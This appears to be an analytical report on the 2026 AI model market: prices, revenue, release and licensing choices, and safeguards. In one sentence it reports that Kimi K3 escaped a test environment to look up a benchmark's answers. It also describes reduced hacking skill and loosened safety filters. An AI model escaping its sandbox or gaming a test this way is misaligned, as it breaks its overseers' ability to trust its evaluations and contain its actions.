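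### List prices and the cost of a finished task

The table gives developers' list prices for a million tokens of output between August and October 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price of output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | open | $0.66, or $1.32 at peak hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | $10 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $15 |
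| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $50 |

DeepSeek is far cheaper than the closed models here, while Moonshot charges as much as one of them. In July, Tunguz found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. Whether a model is open is therefore a poor guide to its price. Moonshot has also raised its prices as its models have improved, from $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3, though it then charged a third less for K3.1 Pro.

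Open weights help customers who want to stay on a cheap older model. Kimi's *Model Pricing* says Moonshot plans to retire all K2 models from its service by the end of December 2026. Using Artificial Analysis's blend of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output, K2.6 costs $0.70 per million tokens and K3.1 Pro costs $1.54. A customer who doesn't want to pay more than twice as much can look for another host that still runs K2.6. Customers generally don't have that option when a developer retires a closed model.

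Price per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis therefore divides the cost of running its index by the number of tasks. For K3's launch in July, Artificial Analysis reported:

| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $1.04 |
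| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $1.80 |

K3 cost customers almost 50% less than Opus 4.8, but only about 10% less than Sol, which scored two points higher. A 10% saving is a weak reason to switch from Sol, particularly for a company that would have to rebuild and retest its software.

These costs are per attempted task, including failures, so paying for retries can easily erase a small difference. Dividing the published cost by the index score does not give the cost per success, because the score is not a success rate.

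Lower effort settings can make the closed model cheaper. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses the harder version 4.3 of the index, Sol cost $0.26 per task and K3 cost $1.15, both at their low settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives $1.10 for Opus 5 at low effort and $2.00 for K3 at maximum effort. These figures don't compare prices for equal work, because work quality differs between settings, even those with the same name.

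Artificial Analysis also identifies models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. On version 4.3 of its index, four companies had such models, and OpenAI had most of them. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A customer who wants the best result for a given budget may therefore choose a closed model, and closed developers compete strongly with one another on price.

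K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task in October on version 4.3.2 of the index. It generated 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million, so comparing list prices alone would make it look cheaper than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* reports a cost of $3.68 and a time of 38.6 minutes per task on version 5.0.1. The increase in cost coincided with a change of tests, while the list price stayed the same. A faster version of the model takes 16.3 minutes and costs $4.42 per task.

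### DeepSeek's price rise

Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or by half roughly every seven and a half months. The price of a particular model can still rise. Mozilla counts DeepSeek's increase of 16 August 2026 as the first rise in the list price of an open model.

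DeepSeek raised the price of a million output tokens at peak hours from $0.28 to $1.32 for V4-Flash and from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4-Pro. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that both models cost half as much outside peak hours.

Some headlines gave a much larger increase of 1,100%, which applies to cached input, the text that the service has already processed and saved. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), the cached-input price for V4-Pro rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens at peak hours, and new input now costs 9 yuan, or about $1.32. With the same blend of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output, a customer's bill rises almost fourfold, from about $0.18 to $0.69 per million tokens. K3.1 Pro still costs more than twice as much.

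Part of the rise reversed an earlier cut. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026) reports an April launch price of $3.48 for output and a 75% discount that DeepSeek made permanent in May. The new peak price is 14% above the launch price, and the off-peak price is 43% below it. The peak price applies for seven hours a day in Beijing, from 9 until noon and from 2 until 6 in the afternoon. A customer who uses V4-Pro evenly around the clock pays an average of $2.56, which is less than the launch price.

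The peak rate may hardly affect American customers. In August, peak hours ran from 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. in New York, so a company there paid the off-peak price throughout the working day. The relevant price of V4-Pro for competition with closed American developers is therefore closer to $1.98 than to $3.96.

DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the peak pricing is consistent with a shortage of computing power. *DeepSeek warns of ‘significant’ price hike for its API services* (2026) links the increase to growing demand. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* points to higher costs across the industry and notes that other Chinese developers had also raised prices in 2026, including Tencent's cloud business, which had done so twice. DeepSeek also had a financial motive, since it was raising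 money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors usually want to see that a company can cover its costs.

Other hosts can serve the same weights, which should limit DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek would have struggled to raise its price fourfold if those hosts had plenty of spare capacity at the old price. The old price was probably too low for most hosts to match, or they were short of chips too. An open model's price can fall to the cost of running it, but it can't stay below that cost for long unless somebody pays the difference.

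In the week beginning 2 November, after the increase, DeepSeek's models still received 31.8% of the requests on OpenRouter, more than any other developer's. This shows only roughly how customers responded, because DeepSeek had released newer models by then and other hosts may have served some of the requests.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue (usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, when its coding agent Claude Code became generally available. Open models improved quickly over the same period, and coding is one of their strengths. If customers had regarded open models as full substitutes, Anthropic could hardly have grown so much while charging several times as much per token as DeepSeek.

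Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, was about $50 billion in late November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to The Wall Street Journal. Open models that were nearly as good had become available shortly before, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI losing customers to them. But Anthropic charges high prices and depends heavily on coding, so competition from open models should have hurt it at least as much.

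Several other explanations fit OpenAI's figure:

- Customers may have moved to other closed models. On OpenRouter, use of Claude Opus 5.5 almost quadrupled over thirty days in the autumn, though the model was new.
- OpenAI may be selling more for less. GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did in September, so OpenAI has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same amount.
- ChatGPT subscriptions may be growing more slowly. Most subscribers are unlikely to compare the cost of tokens at different hosts.

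OpenAI may have lowered the price of GPT-6.1 Sol in response to open models. If so, open models would have reduced OpenAI's revenue without taking many of its customers. We can't tell from total revenue whether this happened. It would help to know what customers stopped buying when they reduced their spending with OpenAI, and where they went instead.

Open models may still have slowed Anthropic's growth. Demand for AI was rising so fast that a company could lose a large share of the easy work to them and still grow. But the figures rule out a general collapse in spending on closed models by late 2026.

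### Cursor's coding models

Some companies build their own models from open weights. The best-documented case is Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2 without saying where the base model came from. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer had intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model name that referred to Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been a mistake not to disclose it.

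*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains how the company made the next version, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says it followed the recipe Cursor had published for Composer 2:

1. Start with the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters.
2. Continue pre-training on a large collection of code.
3. Apply reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's own software, so that the model practises with the tools it will use.

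Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, while Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Cursor designed that test around its own product, so the outside index is better evidence of quality.

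Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as it saved by starting from Kimi. Starting from Kimi was probably worth more than the computing it saved, because Cursor also didn't have to assemble the original training data or risk a failed first large training run.

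The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives a convincing reason for the effort. Cursor sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools through their own low flat-rate subscriptions. As long as Cursor has to buy their models, it has little freedom over its prices. This is the publication's interpretation, but Composer's low price is consistent with it.

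BOE's factory model and the Singaporean language programme also started from open weights, but neither case shows that a closed developer lost a sale. Cursor's case is clearer evidence of lost sales because its customers can choose between Composer and closed models in the same program. Anthropic or OpenAI might have been paid for every task those customers give to Composer.

Cursor named its base model only after an outsider had identified it. Other companies may also have built products on open-weight models without anyone noticing, so a count of publicly known cases probably understates the total.

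## What developers who release weights have chosen

Cursor could build its coding models on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had released the weights for free. A developer that releases weights decides when to do so, on what terms, and what to withhold. These choices often reveal more about the developer than a launch post does, because each can reduce its income or control.

### Selling first and publishing later

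Most of the large releases of 2026 reached customers or testers before the weights became public.

| Model | First offered | Weights published | What the developer kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, paid service | 27 July | nothing stronger known |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | earlier in 2026, as Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 October | Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 5 October, preview | 16 October | nothing stronger known |
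| Mistral Large 4 | about 8 October, preview | 29 October | nothing stronger known |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October, paid service | 4 November | a version with stronger hacking skills |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December, paid service | 1 December | a faster service on Amazon's own chips |

When Moonshot AI put K3 and K3.1 Pro on sale, it announced the date it would release each model's weights. The weights came out 11 days after sales began for K3 and 12 days after for K3.1 Pro.

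By a rough calculation, a leading model earns about 8% of its lifetime revenue in its first 12 days on sale. This assumes that sales hold steady for four weeks and then halve every twelve, based on Zhang and colleagues' finding that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks of its first month on sale. Moonshot gained less than that 8% from being K3's only seller for 12 days, because it would have made many of those sales anyway. It also had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch for lack of computing power, so it could not have served every customer it had to itself.

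The interval has other uses. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 during it and published their results four days before the weights came out. Chip makers and hosts can adapt their software. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its systems by the time the weights appeared. Mistral, a French company, kept training Large 4, so the public received a better model than the early testers had. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%.

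Moonshot waited only one day longer between selling K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights than it had with K3, even though K3.1 Pro was closer to the best closed models. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind them when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In theory, a specialist should become more reluctant to publish as its model gets closer to the best, but Moonshot's delays don't show this.

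Meta and Alibaba protect their sales by keeping a better product closed. Meta published a model that it had already replaced. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba released weights from its top Max line for the first time, but the released model lacks the image input and default million-token window of Qwen3.8-Max, the version it sells.

### What the licences require

A licence can protect a developer's income for much longer than a delay can. The most permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 and the Apache 2.0 licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss, let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the legal notices. Moonshot and Meta attach more conditions to their licences.

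| Model | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | keep the legal notices |
| Kimi K2 | display the model's name in any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | larger sellers of model access need a separate agreement; larger products must display the brand |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | sellers of model access that earn over $20 million in twelve months need a separate agreement |
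| Muse Spark Open | display "Built with Muse"; follow a use policy; companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence |

The $20 million figure appears three times in the table but means different things. K2's limit is $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, while K3.1 Pro's is $20 million a year. A company that passed K2's limit only had to display a name, whereas a host that passes K3.1 Pro's has to negotiate with Moonshot.

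A hosting company that earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, can sell access to DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 without asking anyone. It can sell access to Muse Spark Open if it displays the label and follows Meta's policy. It needs Moonshot's agreement before it sells access to K3.1 Pro. A manufacturer of any size can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, because the conditions don't apply to internal use. TechInformed reports that the K3 licence defines internal use as use that doesn't make the software, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties.

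Moonshot's terms thus mainly affect companies that compete with its own paid service. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that developers set such limits to negotiate a share of hosts' revenue. A revenue share weakens the pressure an open model puts on closed models' prices. If a host needs $3 per task to cover its costs and Moonshot takes 20% of the host's price, the host has to charge $3.75, and a closed competitor can also charge 75 cents more. This effect is modest, and the K3 licence did not keep hosts away, since six were selling access within three days of the release.

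Meta's revenue limit counts revenue from a company's whole business, so it affects large companies in any industry if they deploy Muse in a product. The licence's conditions also cover Muse's outputs and any models derived from Muse. Lambert thinks this makes it legally unclear whether a developer may train another model on Muse's answers. The licence allows internal research and applications.

These terms are hard to enforce. Lambert notes that no court has tested the Muse licence and expects many users to ignore it. Almost nobody complied, Lambert adds, when Meta and Moonshot earlier required products to display a model's name. Cursor put Composer 2 on sale without naming the model it was built on. The rule about selling access is easier to enforce, because hosts have to advertise the models they offer. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo rather than use a standard one.

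### The hacking material that Moonshot removed

Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking material from its training, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot's in-house exploit test shows how much skill the model lost.

Out of 200 tasks like those in the test, a version trained without the cuts would solve 181 (90.5%), the published version 162 (81%) and K3 about 67 (33.3%). The cuts therefore reduced the improvement over K3 from 114 tasks to 95, or by about a sixth. Percentages understate the effect near the top of the scale, where the remaining tasks are the hardest. Measured in odds, as CAISI does, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the improvement. On either measure, K3.1 Pro is far better at writing exploits than the model it replaced.

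The method explains much of this result. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, Moonshot removed the material from the reinforcement learning tasks and from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more carefully selected text. It did not repeat the pre-training, so K3.1 Pro started from the same base as K3 and kept whatever that base had learned about security from its original training text. Bengio and colleagues reported that leaving dangerous material out of training can be much more effective than later defences, but Moonshot left it out of only the later stages.

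A second reason is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, guess at a fault, run a test and try again when it fails. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro intensively on ordinary tasks of this kind, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%. Even if a developer removes training material labelled as hacking, a model that it sells to programmers still has to be able to debug.

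Whether Moonshot met its own goal depends on the test. In its in-house test, the published model, K3.1 Pro, scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which reached 85.7%. But in outside figures from Artificial Analysis, reported by Franzen, K3.1 Pro scored 64% on a combined index of security skills, above the 57% for a recent version of V4.1-Flash. K3 had scored 41%.

The index is inconclusive because part of it measures defence. In one of its tests, CyberGym-E2E, a model must find, reproduce and repair flaws in open-source programs. K3.1 Pro scored 95%, which could explain much of its lead on the index. GLM-5.3, which is good at writing attacks, scored only 29% in figures published by Mistral. More worryingly, the UK AI Security Institute later found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated company network and refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had reduced the model's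 skill somewhat but had not made it refuse to carry out attacks.

Moonshot still made the removal deliberately. It had a stronger version, measured the difference and published the weaker one, although some buyers who test their own security would have preferred the stronger one. The removal is also harder to undo than a refusal, because a user can't recover the missing skill by rewording a request. A user with enough suitable exercises could try to train the skill back in.

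Moonshot says rival open models affected this decision, because it used their abilities as the limit on what it would release. If DeepSeek publishes a model that solves 90.5% of the tasks, that limit will rise and the same rule will allow Moonshot to publish its uncut version. If every developer follows this rule, the least cautious one sets the limit for all of them.

Moonshot also had other reasons to appear careful. Constantin reports that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and that Moonshot was under pressure from Washington. These reasons explain why Moonshot wanted to show restraint, but not why it defined restraint by comparison with other open models, so at least that part of the decision was probably a response to those models.

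### OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025

The best-supported case of a developer releasing a model's weights because of a rival is more than a year old. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, in reply to a question about open models, that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

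OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about six and a half months after R1, which was enough time to plan, train and test models of their size. Altman's remark was awkward for a company that had published no language model weights since 2019, so it is more credible than a statement in a launch post. OpenAI may have had other reasons, including requests from businesses that wanted to run models on their own machines, but businesses were already making those requests before January 2025. R1 very likely changed OpenAI's decision, judging by the three criteria of timing, stated reasons and competing explanations.

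R1 seems to have led OpenAI to publish some weights, but not those of its best model. OpenAI described the larger gpt-oss model as about equal to o4-mini, a small model it already sold. Two days later it released GPT-5, its new flagship, without publishing the weights.

### Meta's return to open weights

Between 15 October and 1 December 2026, four Western companies published the weights of models with between 500 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Before that, Chinese developers had released almost all open-weight models of this size. Lambert estimates that without the models from Meta and Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

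K3's weights came out 80 days before the first of these releases. That is too short for a company to conceive and train a large model, but long enough to decide to publish one it already has. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as a version of a model that Meta had already launched. Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed in April, and Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes the October release as a reversal.

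Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justifies the release by arguing that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open releases help safety research. It does not cite any rival as a reason. The title compares the model only with others from the US, which suggests that Meta did not consider it the best open model in the world. Lambert places the model above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and K3.

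By October, Meta had little to lose by opening Muse Spark 1.2, because anyone could already download a better model and Meta itself had moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Competition from free models did not lead Meta to open Wonder as well. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that its representative Alexandr Wang cited security and performance.

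Several other causes could have produced the same decision:

- Meta had published its Llama models for years, so April may have been the exception and October a return to habit.
- It earns its money from advertising and loses little when it gives a model away.
- It could expect many users even though it came late. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality.

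Meta also aimed at desktop use, which K3 doesn't serve well. It promotes its model as the first of its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3, as downloaded, would need at least four. A company that only wanted to match K3 would have had less reason to stress desktop use. Competition from Chinese models is a plausible cause of the release, and the timing fits, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for gpt-oss.

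Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to resist misuse because the weights would be public. Lambert estimates that this lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point. Meta says the model met the thresholds for release in the company's risk framework. Someone with the weights can undo safety training more easily than they can reverse Moonshot's approach, which was to reduce what its model could do.

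### Reflection AI and Mistral

Reflection AI's statements refer to Chinese open models much more directly. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) names the target in its headline and quotes the chief executive's argument that a customer can own its intelligence only if the model is open. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says the likely customers are Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to.

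Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters but scored lower than the leading Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to the developers' own results, so Reflection competes on the cost of a finished task. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explains that the company trained Beam to use fewer tokens than other models of its size. This is a sensible strategy for a company that is behind its rivals. If a rival charges half as much per token, Beam is still cheaper if it uses less than half as many tokens.

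This looks like a real response, because the product makes most sense in a market where the strongest free models are Chinese. If American companies had published models as good as K3, buyers who avoid Chinese software would have needed Beam less. The influence probably came from the long run of Chinese releases since R1 rather than from K3 itself. GLM-5.2 came out in June, less than four months before the preview of Beam, and Reflection must have begun work on its model before then.

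Reflection had other incentives. It had deals with several US government agencies and computing agreements worth billions of dollars, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). It also had no established closed model whose sales an open release could hurt. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also published its post-training methods. A new company gains more from becoming known than from keeping such methods secret, but an established one might decide differently.

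The evidence that rivals influenced Mistral's decision to release weights is weaker. Mistral has published open models since 2023, so it would probably have published Large 4 whatever its rivals did. Stanciuc reports that customer feedback guided the additional training, and that early testers in governments and companies had asked for more control over how long the model reasons, but neither explains why Mistral released the weights.

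Rival open models may have influenced how good Mistral wanted Large 4 to be before publishing it. At the preview, Large 4 was 12 points behind GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Three weeks later it was one point ahead, and Mistral called it the strongest open model for agentic coding. The lead depended on the test set-up, since in Amazon's own runs Large 4 scored 30.1% and GLM-5.3 scored 36.9%. It was also brief, because six days after Mistral's release Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which had already scored 67% in Artificial Analysis's test.

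Meta was already preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2 before Reflection and Mistral announced their models' scores. Wang had said so when Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Lambert sees a race in the order of the October releases, because Meta published the weights of a stronger model after the other two companies announced their scores but before either had published its weights. Since Meta had already made its decision, those announcements could have affected at most the date of its release.

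### Amazon and Alibaba

Ergo's launch post contains more comparisons with rival open models than any of the other launch posts. Amazon ranks Ergo first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public tests, for example by 63.3% to 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo leads K3.1 Pro by 65.4% to 58.6% and costs $1.41 per task, against $1.58. Amazon chose those tasks, so its customers may not see the same advantage.

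These comparisons show what Amazon sees as Ergo's competitors, but not why it made Ergo, because companies compare their products with rivals in any case. Amazon says it made Ergo because its customers wanted control. The main sign that the Chinese releases mattered is still that some of those customers asked for an American open model.

The way Amazon sells Ergo supports a different explanation. Amazon published the weights on the day it began selling access, so it didn't try to be the only seller. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a "Turbo" mode, in limited preview, that produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's newest chips, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service on Amazon's cloud. Anyone can download Ergo, but a customer who wants that speed has to rent Amazon's hardware.

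Peter DeSantis, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's models and chips, said the company would also adapt other developers' models to the same chips. Amazon can therefore sell computing whether customers choose Ergo or a competitor's model. Chinese models probably made American customers ask for an alternative sooner, but Amazon's interest in selling computing explains the decision at least as well.

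Alibaba also has a large cloud business, and much of the same reasoning applies to Qwen3.8. Its decision to open its top tier fits the idea that keeping a model's weights secret is less valuable once a similar model is free. On recent versions of Artificial Analysis's index, Qwen3.8 scored 40 and K3 scored 44, so a closed Qwen3.8 would have had to compete with a better model that anyone could download. Alibaba kept image input and the longer default context window for paying customers on its own cloud, and it could still sell those features separately after K3's release. But Alibaba had released smaller Qwen models for years and built a large community of developers around them, so opening a bigger one could simply have been the next step. Alibaba has made no statement as candid as Altman's in 2025, and its change of policy is consistent with pressure from Moonshot but does not prove it.

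## What developers who keep weights closed have chosen

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their most capable models closed in 2026. Google also publishes small open models such as Gemma 4 31B, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, so neither company objects to open weights as such. Open models from China could still have affected what the three companies charge and who can use their most capable models.

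K3 first forced developers who keep weights closed to take a public position. Moonshot put the model on sale on 16 July, and reports soon followed that US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later, OpenAI joined Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. K3's debut triggered the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

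OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a company can worry about the strongest open models and still oppose banning all open models. In a later appeal to Congress, OpenAI wrote that most open models compete "not at the frontier, but on cost, control, and latency".

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Critics still suspected a commercial motive, and the news site TNW quoted one who thought Anthropic had not signed because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy".

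K3 clearly caused this round of statements. But signing a letter costs a company very little, and the decisions that do cost money are harder to trace to open models.

### Prices after Kimi K3

OpenAI made the largest price cut. When K3 came out, OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, the company was selling GPT-6.1 Sol at half GPT-5.6 Sol's price per token. It was also selling a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at five times GPT-6.1 Sol's price, so its best model cost two and a half times as much as before.

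The timing allows for a response to K3. In July a task cost $1.04 with Sol and $0.94 with K3. If Sol used the same number of tokens, halving its price would have cut its cost per task to about $0.52, well below K3's. OpenAI's remark that open models compete on cost also suggests that the company watches their prices.

However, Moonshot seems to have followed OpenAI in the next price change. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October at exactly GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, a third less than it had charged for K3. OpenAI may equally have set those prices to compete with Anthropic, or because it had found a cheaper way to run the model. A shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation, since a company short of chips has a reason to raise prices, as DeepSeek did in August.

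Anthropic changed its list prices less. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.6 in February. Fable 5 stayed at $50 after K3's release, although K3 scored within three points of it on the Intelligence Index. If near-equal open models quickly forced down the price of the best closed ones, Fable 5's price should have been among the first to fall.

### Fewer blocked requests

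A closed developer can also attract customers by making its safeguards intervene less often. At the start of September, about five weeks after K3's weights came out, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the updates addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

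Such a change can be worth as much as a price cut. In the earlier example, a task is worth $100, a closed model succeeds at it 80% of the time, and an open model costing $3 succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose a filter sends some of the closed model's tasks to a weaker model that succeeds only 60% of the time.

| Share of tasks passed to the weaker model | Closed product's success rate | Highest price a customer will pay |
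|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | $13.00 |
| 14% | 77.2% | $10.20 |
| 35% | 73% | $6.00 |

In Moonshot's test of long coding jobs, this happened 35% of the time with Fable 5, and a 60% reduction would lower that to 14%. Most customers probably encountered the filter less often than that, so the real gain would be smaller. But the example shows why a developer with a close open rival might work on its filters before changing its prices.

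A filter may intervene less often because it has become more accurate or because it offers weaker protection. Determining which is true would require knowing how many harmful requests now get through.

It is also doubtful that open models prompted the change. Customers had complained about the filters, which is reason enough to adjust them. That same week, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Open models put both companies under pressure, so if that pressure had been decisive, both would probably have loosened their safeguards.

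Competition between the two companies is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists several causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, including Fable's rules on retaining customer data, the poor reception of recent Opus models and the strength of Astra, but not open models. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to keep customers satisfied.

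### The pace of release

OpenAI or Anthropic made one release every 51 days on average, according to an analysis that Cloutier and colleagues published on 21 August. K3's weights had appeared less than a month earlier, so almost all the releases in that average came before K3. The long run of Chinese models since DeepSeek-R1 could have contributed to this pace, but so could OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other's launches.

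AI itself may also have sped up model development. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. A company that develops models faster will release them more often, whether or not competitors are close behind.

Opus 5 is the release most often linked to K3, because it came out only a few days later. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a model in that time, so K3 could at most have changed the launch date.

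The race argument predicts that leaders will also test less when a follower gets close. The available evidence doesn't show this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with outside testers. But the grades came out in July, so they can't reflect a later reaction to K3, and a company can run a broad set of tests in a hurry.

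### Vetted access to Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, three months before K3. Its Project Glasswing programme lets organisations it has vetted use its models to find and repair security flaws without receiving the weights. In June Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said in the announcement that it expected that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies might have Mythos-class models and might release them without similar safeguards. This forecast is the clearest sign that Anthropic saw vetted access as a way to use the limited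 time before others caught up.

OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly. On 10 August, two weeks after K3's weights came out, it published a post called "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. Open models are an obvious reason for that window to narrow, though the title does not mention them.

Anthropic's forecast was slightly too slow. According to Anthropic's own researchers, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached the hacking level of Mythos Preview in August. K3.1 Pro, roughly equal to Mythos 5 in hacking, followed in November. These models came from two companies rather than the "many" in the forecast, but an attacker needs only one company's model.

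Organisations that joined earlier gained more time. If GLM-5.3 marks the end of the period, the April partners had about four months and those who joined in June had two or three. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would give later partners more time. Either way, Anthropic could have helped the water companies and hospitals more by admitting them in April, although every additional user raises the risk of a leak.

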